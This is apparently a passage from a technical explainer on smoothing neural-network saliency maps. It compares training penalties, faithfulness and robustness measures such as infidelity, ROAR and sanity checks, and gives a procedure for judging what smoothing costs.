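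Training takes more time and memory with more baselines. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), each training step for ResNet-50 with 32 baselines per image took 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long as with the paper's own attribution method, and needed about 3.5 times the memory.

Erion and colleagues report the following accuracies on clean images:

| Data and network | No penalty | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
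|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.0% | 92.5% | 85% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 70.9% | 69.9% | 67.4% |

For CIFAR-10, the stronger penalty had ten times the weight of the weaker one. For ImageNet, the researchers trained an already trained network for one more epoch with the penalty, then for another quarter of an epoch with the penalty's weight doubled. Increasing the penalty beyond a certain point reduced accuracy to chance.

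They chose the CIFAR-10 weights that minimised the penalty while lowering test accuracy by at most 1% or 10%. The rule is sensible, but choosing the weights on a separate validation set would give a fairer estimate of the remaining accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, the network with the stronger penalty was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, while the weaker penalty helped only modestly. The researchers had not trained the network on noisy images, which suggests that the penalty made it depend less on fine detail. After the extra training on ImageNet, maps from Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient also looked clearer, although the penalty applied only to expected gradients. This is further evidence that the network itself changed, but the researchers judged the maps' clarity by eye from example pictures.

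Penalising differences between the scores of similar features can also improve accuracy if the choice of similar features adds useful knowledge. Erion and colleagues used the activity of patients' genes to predict how leukaemia cells would respond to drugs, with data on 218 patients and 145 drugs. They penalised differences between the scores of genes that a biological network links. The neural network trained with this penalty predicted drug responses significantly better than the same neural network without it. Replacing the biological network with a random one brought no significant improvement, and neither did extra training without the penalty. This is good evidence that the biological information caused the gain.

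The gene penalty uses averages over all patients, so it does not require a smooth map for any one patient. The researchers also found that the highest-scoring genes belonged to many more known biological pathways, but they point out that this is expected from a penalty that spreads credit among related genes. The better predictions are therefore stronger evidence for the penalty than the more plausible list of genes.

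### Penalising high frequencies in DNA

A total variation penalty can discourage a network from using evidence that occurs in several separate places. In *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning* (2020), Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje found this problem in networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The proteins recognise motifs, which are patterns of about 6 to 20 bases (DNA letters). If every base in a motif has a score of 6 and the bases around it have 0, the motif adds 12 to the total variation, so a network could reduce the penalty by ignoring it.

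Their alternative splits the scores along the sequence into waves and calculates each wave's share of the total size. The penalty is

1 − Σ (weight of the wave × its share)

Waves up to a chosen frequency have a weight of 1, and faster waves have gradually smaller weights. The researchers chose that frequency by assuming that no motif is shorter than six or seven bases. If the scores contain no faster waves, the penalty is zero, however many motifs the network uses. Because the penalty depends on each wave's share of the total, the network cannot lower it by shrinking all the scores.

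On four datasets, the best networks trained with this penalty were 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the best without it. The maps also depended less on the random starting weights, which is a different kind of stability from robustness. The similarity between maps from different training runs rose by 21% to 63%.

The strongest evidence comes from artificial sequences, where the researchers knew the positions of the motifs. With the penalty, 66% of the importance fell on motifs, compared with 22% without it. The penalty applied to the input gradient during training, but the researchers calculated these importance scores with DeepSHAP, which compares a sequence with shuffled versions of itself. The benefit therefore extended beyond the penalised scores.

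They compared their penalty with total variation on one of the four datasets. When they set both weights by the same rule, predictions were worse with the total-variation penalty than with no penalty. Both penalties scored 0.616 for placing high attributions in the regions where the protein binds, compared with 0.595 for no penalty. Tuning the total-variation weight for better predictions reduced its score to 0.601, and its prediction loss was still higher, at 0.268 against 0.262.

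The Fourier penalty is thus the better choice for DNA. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it would also help with images, but they did not test this. The penalty's advantage depends on knowing roughly how wide the evidence is. If a network for medical scans must detect both large tumours and hairline fractures, any frequency limit low enough to remove most speckle may also reduce the network's use of the fractures.

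### Adversarial training with blurred feature maps

Adversarial training searches for a small change to each training image that raises the network's loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. This makes the predictions harder to disturb. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines it with blurring inside the network. A feature map records how strongly one of the network's filters responds at each position, and the method adds a blurred version of these maps to the originals:

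new maps = original maps + mix(blurred maps)

The block blurs each feature map separately over 3 × 3 squares of values, then mixes the maps at each position using learned weights. The researchers place it after the network's first convolutional or residual block.

Keeping the original maps preserves detail, but it also means the block does not force the gradient to be smooth. Suppose a gradient of (0, 6, 0) passes back through a block with one feature map, a mixing weight of 1, and a blur that turns the gradient into (1.5, 3, 1.5). Adding the original and blurred gradients gives (1.5, 9, 1.5). The jump between neighbours is smaller relative to the total score, but the spike remains. Earlier layers can also add new variation before the gradient reaches the pixels.

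The table shows results for the input gradient. Accuracy under attack is the share of correct predictions after the search for harmful changes. Output instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, so lower is better. Faithfulness measures how much the output falls when the program removes the highest-scoring pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings.

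| Data and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
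| Imagenette: accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Imagenette: sparsity (Gini index) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette: output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette: faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

On Imagenette, adversarial training increases the error rate from 3.7% to 29.2%, and blurring raises it to 33.4%. Accuracy under attack is still hardly better than guessing among the ten classes. The researchers measured map quality only on images that all three networks classified correctly, so the map quality results leave out the images on which retraining caused new mistakes.

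Maps from adversarially trained networks were more robust to input noise than maps from ordinary networks, keeping more of their structure when the researchers added noise that did not change the prediction. Blurring helped further, especially on Imagenette. However, adversarial training worsened output instability, and blurring only partly reversed this for the input gradient.

The formula for output instability may explain some of this conflict. It divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. If a map changes by 10% while the class scores change by 0.05, the ratio is 2. If retraining reduces these changes to 5% and 0.02, the ratio rises to 2.5 even though the map has become more robust. The formula also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 counts for more than a fall from 6 to 3. This penalizes sparse maps, which have many scores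 near zero.

The benefit of blurring is also uncertain because the differences are small. According to the paper's formula, the Gaussian filter for Imagenette has a standard deviation of about 34 pixels but covers only 3 × 3 values, so its nine weights are almost equal and it is nearly a plain average. Yet the network's output instability was 2.52 with a plain average and 2.77 with the Gaussian. This difference is larger than the improvement from 2.88 to 2.77 that the paper attributes to Gaussian blurring, so chance variation between training runs could account for that improvement.

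The measures cover sparsity, stability and faithfulness, but not smoothness. The example pictures look more coherent with blurring, but testing whether the maps became smoother would require putting the maps of all three networks on the same scale and measuring their total variation.

In the user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5, then compared maps side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand.

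| Response | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. Blurring improved ratings for sufficient information more than ratings for trust. The higher trust is not necessarily good, because on CIFAR-10 the network with blurring makes about twice as many mistakes on normal images as the ordinary network. A clear map could therefore lead people to trust the less accurate model, so anyone showing these maps should report the model's accuracy beside them.

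### Choosing a training method

For image models, a weak total-variation penalty is the most direct way to make neighbouring scores similar. If the evidence has a known minimum width, a Fourier penalty may interfere less with separate pieces of evidence. Softplus needs no extra gradient calculations, so it is worth trying when a convolutional network is being designed anyway. Adversarial training makes more sense when resistance to tampering is also a goal.

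It is best to train an ordinary model alongside the smoother one, with several random starting points for each. Comparing their overall accuracy is not enough, because the smoother model may fail mainly on cases where the evidence is small or finely detailed. If those cases matter, it is usually safer to keep the ordinary model and show a smoothed map beside its raw gradient.

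## Checking what smoothing cost

Showing the raw and smoothed maps side by side reveals how they differ, but not which one describes the model better. Judging that requires comparing their faithfulness and robustness at several smoothing strengths, and the result depends on the definition of faithfulness. Smoothing always lowers faithfulness on the gradient measure, but it can make a map better at predicting what happens when features are missing.

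### Why the measure matters

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) can give either result. At the input (1.01, 1) it outputs 1.01, and its gradient is (1, 0) because a tiny change to the smaller feature has no effect. The smoothest map with the same total is (0.5, 0.5). A feature's score times its value is the predicted drop in output when that feature becomes zero.

| Removed | Actual drop | Gradient's prediction | Even map's prediction |
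|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.505 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| Total squared error | | 1.00 | 0.495 |

The gradient greatly overestimates the effect of removing x₁, which hardly lowers the output because x₂ is almost as large. The even map has about half the gradient's total error, although its squared distance from the gradient is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

Part of this advantage comes from smaller scores. Halving the gradient to (0.5, 0), without any smoothing, also reduces the error to 0.50. It is fairer to compare the maps after multiplying each by the factor that minimizes its error. The gradient's error is then 0.50 and the even map's is 0.33, so sharing the score between the features does help.

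The even map is also more robust. At (1, 1.01), the gradient changes to (0, 1), a squared distance of 2 from the first gradient, while the even map and its error stay the same.

At (1.01, 1), averaging over noisy inputs and filtering heavily across features both give roughly this even map, (0.5, 0.5). At (1, 0.2), where x₁ is clearly larger, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the gradient at (1, 0), with a removal error of 0.04. The filter still gives (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.26. So an improvement in faithfulness from averaging is not evidence that filtering would improve it too.

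*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that faithfulness measures can disagree because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Some definitions of faithfulness include robustness. For example, *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists similar explanations for similar inputs among the criteria for a faithful method. By that criterion, the flip from (1, 0) to (0, 1) counts against the gradient's faithfulness.

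### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn the removal test into a general measure. The user chooses a set of changes I to subtract from the input x, and compares the drop that the map φ predicts with the actual one:

infidelity = average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds the results. If the three removals in the table are equally likely, the infidelity is 0.33 for the gradient and 0.165 for the even map.

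The best map depends on which changes to the input are considered. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best map approaches the gradient. For the three removals from the maximum function, the best map is about (0.34, 0.33). Distance from the gradient therefore measures how well a map accounts for tiny changes, whereas removal tests measure how well it accounts for large ones. A user who wants to know which part of a photograph mattered is usually asking about large changes.

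Their measure of robustness, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a chosen distance. A map that never changes has a perfect score, so they ask whether smoothing can lower sensitivity without raising infidelity. They prove that averaging maps over nearby inputs makes the sensitivity no higher than the average sensitivity at those inputs. For infidelity, they give this bound:

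infidelity of the averaged map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the nearby maps

C₁ is small if the model's response to a change in the input varies between nearby inputs by much less than the maps' error in predicting that response. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, and is small if the nearby maps' errors mostly cancel. Averaging the gradients of the maximum function at (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) gives C₁ = 0.00015 and C₂ = 0.495 at the first input, so the bound is about half the average infidelity of the two gradients. The bound is negative or undefined unless C₁ is below 1/4, so the theorem's limit of 1/√2 must be a mistake.

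The table shows how SmoothGrad changed the average scores over 50 images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Infidelity in the first row is based on changes towards a noisy blank image, while in the other rows it is based on removing square patches, so the first row's infidelity can't be compared with the others.

| Map and data | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
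| Gradient times input, MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Gradient times input, ImageNet | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad improves both measures for every method and dataset. That is clearly true for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 sensitivity did not change, and the infidelity improvement on ImageNet is small enough to be due to chance. They also stress that the smoothing has to be modest. As they widened the noise, infidelity first fell and then rose.

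Lower infidelity did not necessarily help people. In a small experiment, 16 participants looked at maps and judged whether a network recognised birds and frogs by the picture or by a caption beside it. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Participants were right 88% of the time with maps optimised specifically for the choice between picture and caption.

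### How the removed area can bias a test

Removing single pixels counts all smoothing as an error, while removing large patches can miss it entirely. Take the earlier model 6x₂, with all three pixels at a brightness of 1:

| Map | Squared error, one pixel at a time | Squared error, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 3, 1.5) | 13.5 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 24 | 0 |

All three maps correctly predict that removing the whole patch lowers the output by 6, but only the single-pixel test shows that the smoothed maps assign credit to pixels that don't affect the model's output.

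Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove squares from photographs, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain. This is a good reason to include patches, but patches also give smooth maps an advantage. A fairer test uses several patch sizes, with at least one smaller than the width of the filter.

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so shrinking the scores doesn't change the results. But the results do depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Suppose a row of seven pixels has the brightness values (0, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0). A speckled map ranks the second, fourth and sixth pixels highest, and a smooth map ranks the middle three highest.

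| Fill | After removing the speckled map's pixels | After removing the smooth map's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Straight line between remaining pixels | (0, 2, 4, 4, 4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0) |

In a deletion test, blacking out the pixels that the speckled map ranks highest creates sharp stripes. If these stripes disrupt the network, its output drops and the map scores well, even if the network had not relied on those pixels. Filling the pixels by interpolation restores most of what was deleted for the speckled map, which favours the smooth map. An insertion test can also favour smooth maps, since isolated dots on a blank background look less like a photograph than a connected patch does.

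ROAD, a test Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces removed pixels with a noisy average of the surrounding ones. This makes the removal harder to detect, but the test still isn't neutral about smoothness. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues add that many methods define their scores relative to a baseline such as black, so a test that uses another fill may measure something different from what the map shows.

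### Retraining the model before testing it

Networks rarely see images with missing pixels during training, so a drop in accuracy may occur because the altered images are unfamiliar. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and retraining the network. If the map found the important pixels, the retrained network should be inaccurate. For many popular maps, accuracy fell no more than it did when pixels were removed at random.

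Cai and colleagues trace much of this failure to pixels with negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so strongly negative pixels remain, although they may contain useful information. For example, suppose the network gives "cat" and "dog" equal scores, and a patch of fur then raises the cat score by 1 and the dog score by 2. The probability of "cat" falls from 50% to 27%, so the fur gets a negative attribution for "cat" even though it is on the cat. A retrained network can still learn to recognise cats from that fur.

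Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores fixes this problem. Another solution is to keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and measure how accurate the network becomes. Cai and colleagues retrain only the final layer, using a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training passes, which is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. This also keeps the test closer to the original model, because full retraining can teach a network to rely on evidence that the original model did not use.

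They combine the two approaches by measuring the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing those with the largest absolute scores. Higher values are better, and a negative value means the network was more accurate without the pixels ranked as important than with them.

| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
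| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in all five cases. Adding noise to Integrated Gradients also raised its score to about 30 on both ImageNet networks. These results are the best evidence that averaging over inputs can improve faithfulness as measured by the effect of missing pixels, although the gain on STL-10 is small. The experiments did not include filters that smooth across pixels.

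It is less clear why the noise helped Integrated Gradients so much on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that a straight path from the baseline can hide interactions between features. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both features score zero because the output is zero along the whole path. But noise doesn't fix this example, because the gradient for x₁ at a noisy point on the path is twice the difference between the two noise values, which averages to zero.

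Retraining does not remove the bias caused by the shape of the removed area either. In the row of seven pixels, a network retrained on the second, fourth and sixth can infer the third and fifth from their neighbours, while one retrained on the middle three gets only the top of the hill. Tests that keep pixels may therefore favour speckled maps, and tests that remove them may favour smooth ones. Purely random removal is also scattered, so it is an unsuitable baseline for a smooth map. Random noise put through the same filter is a better one.

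### What smoothing does for robustness

Most research on smoothing and robustness concerns smoothing over inputs rather than mixing the scores of neighbouring pixels. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's own robustness determines how robust its explanations are. Combining a non-robust model with a kernel, which in effect averages over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust. They also prove that, for SmoothGrad, such a gain can reduce faithfulness, and they support their theory with tests of six explanation methods on four types of network.

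Tan and Tian show that a trade-off exists, but they do not show that every amount of smoothing makes every map less faithful, so their result is consistent with the finding that modest smoothing can lower infidelity. Results from Yeh and colleagues fit the claim that robust models give robust explanations without extra smoothing. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of gradient times input from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Adding SmoothGrad then lowered infidelity only to 0.35. However, this approach requires retraining the model, which is extra work for anyone who did not already want the retrained model.

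Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measure faithfulness by distance from the unsmoothed map, so smoothing cannot improve faithfulness by this measure. They prove an upper limit on the distance that grows in proportion to the noise, and in their tests the distance grew steadily. For some models it does not grow. Averaging leaves the map of 6x₂ unchanged, for example, so the distance stays at zero.

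They use "stability" to mean consistency between training runs, not robustness. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in their maps. SmoothGrad doubled the overlap score from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 57 shared pixels to about 109. They recommend less smoothing for debugging a model's mistakes, where that model's quirks matter, and more for studying patterns in the world that any well-trained model should find.

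Ajalloeian and colleagues evaluated methods that smooth either the explanation map or the model's decision surface, which limits how quickly the map changes from input to input. The smoothed maps were better than the gradient in some settings and worse in others. They were robust mainly to additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. Attacks that combined these with non-additive changes, such as slightly distorting the image, could still manipulate the maps. Testing robustness only with random noise could easily miss this weakness.

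*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) presents MeTFA, which also smooths over inputs but relies on the median rather than the mean. It computes maps for many noisy copies of the input and treats each pixel separately. If a pixel scores 0.1 in nine copies and 1 in the tenth, the mean is 0.19, while the median is 0.1. With ten independent copies, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the true median with about 98% confidence. MeTFA averages the scores within such a range, so a single extreme score has no effect. It can also mark a pixel as significantly important if its median score is reliably above a chosen threshold.

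In tests on images, MeTFA was more stable than SmoothGrad. It slightly changed the usual insertion and deletion scores, and it did better on versions of those scores that average over noisy images. Those versions suit a user who cares about a neighbourhood of similar inputs, but they also resemble what MeTFA is designed to stabilise. MeTFA's median can also misrepresent a pixel like the one in the earlier ReLU example. If the pixel's gradient is 11 in slightly more than half the noisy copies and −9 in the rest, the median is 11, although the output rises at an average rate of only about 1.

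*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* gives a guarantee instead of a measured average. For each noisy copy of an image, the method marks which pixels rank in the top K%. It certifies a pixel as important if the probability of being in this group exceeds a threshold τ, certifies it as unimportant if the probability of being outside exceeds τ, and otherwise gives no answer. The votes come from different inputs, with no mixing between pixels. The certificate holds, with high confidence, for any change to the image smaller than

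R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.1. This limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole image. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels wide, it allows a change of about a fifteenth of one grey level per value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

The guarantee is therefore strict but covers only tiny changes. It applies to the certified labels produced by voting, so the raw map can still change, and it does not cover faithfulness. The researchers measure faithfulness separately, with a deletion test. Among 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, they found that LRP and RISE had the best balance.

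### Checking that the map depends on the model

A map can look convincing but contain little information about the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They gradually replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Gan and colleagues recount that many methods kept highlighting edges in the image, much as a simple edge detector would.

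Yeh and colleagues ran a version of this test on ResNet-50, randomising only the final layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, so lower is better. The last column shows their own method, which minimises infidelity when square patches are removed.

| Scores | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Optimised for squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
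| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

SmoothGrad slightly lowered the gradient's correlation when the maps kept their signs but raised it when they did not, so whether averaging seems to help can depend on how the map is drawn. Tadesse and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for the claim that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM can lack faithfulness, while Ye and Farnia cite it as showing that SmoothGrad passes the test. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* points out that passing is only a minimum requirement. A map could change completely when the weights change and still be wrong both times.

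Filtering across pixels can make a map fail by erasing the differences that the test measures. Suppose the trained network's map is (6, 0, 0) and the randomised network's is (0, 0, 6). The squared distance between them is 72. Filtering with s = 0.5 gives (3.75, 1.5, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.5, 3.75), which reduces the squared distance to 18, and very heavy filtering turns both maps into (2, 2, 2). If the raw map passes and the filtered one fails, the filter is probably too strong.

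### A procedure for the comparison

1. Decide what the map is for, and choose the main faithfulness measure before looking at any smoothed maps. Distance from the gradient suits questions about tiny changes. Removal tests suit questions about which regions mattered.
2. Compute the raw map and at least four smoothed versions, from barely smoothed to nearly flat. Change only one kind of smoothing at a time.
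3. For each version, calculate the smoothness loss or total variation, the distance from the gradient, and the removal error for single pixels and for patches of several sizes. Use two different fills, and give every map its best scale before measuring the removal error.
4. Make small changes to the image that leave the model's output almost unchanged, including slight shifts or rotations as well as noise. After undoing any shift or rotation, record the average and largest change in the map.
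5. Score two controls at the same smoothing strengths: random noise put through the same filter, and the map of a network with randomised weights.
6. Repeat this on a set of images, and report the spread and the worst cases as well as the averages. For methods that add noise, repeat it with new random draws.

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, warns that two maps can be close in distance but have different top features. Step 4 should therefore also record how many of the top-ranked pixels stay the same. For the maximum function, SmoothGrad with a noise of 0.2 gives (0.51, 0.49) at (1.01, 1) and (0.49, 0.51) at (1, 1.01). Smoothing reduces the squared distance between the two maps from 2 to less than 0.002, but the top feature still switches.

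A table for the maximum function shows what such a report might look like. The maps come from the earlier weighted objective with r = 0 and a similarity of 1 between the two features. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 0.2) have the same gradient, so they have the same smoothed maps.

| Smoothing weight s | Map | Squared distance from gradient | Removal error at (1.01, 1) | Removal error at (1, 0.2) | Squared change between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) |
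|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.1 | (0.86, 0.14) | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Very large | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.26 | 0 |

Distance from the gradient is smallest with no smoothing, while robustness keeps improving as smoothing increases. Removal error is lowest with heavy smoothing at (1.01, 1) but with only light smoothing at (1, 0.2). Giving each map its best scale changes the errors in the fifth column to 0.020, 0.015, 0.014 and 0.027, so s = 0.5 is then slightly better than s = 0.1. Reporting only one input, strength or measure could make smoothing look either harmful or helpful.

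Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, argue that if an explanation changes a lot with arbitrary settings, people have reason to doubt that it is correct. Reporting results for a range of smoothing weights s shows whether the explanation changes in this way. If the same region ranks highest from s = 0.1 to s = 0.5, the choice of weight within that range hardly matters. If the top region changes, the report should include both maps.

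*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that higher fidelity in such tests indicates that the map better describes the model's current behaviour, but does not show that the model relies on the evidence its designers intended.

### Signs of too much smoothing

The smoothing is probably too strong if:

- the removal error for small patches keeps rising, while tests with large patches show no change;
- filtered random noise scores about as well as the map;
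- maps for different classes, or for the trained and randomised networks, become nearly identical;
- robustness keeps improving only because every image gets nearly the same map;
- many pixels in the highlighted area can be removed, separately or together, without affecting the output;
- a small mark that is known to change the output, such as one added to a test image for this purpose, no longer stands out in the map.
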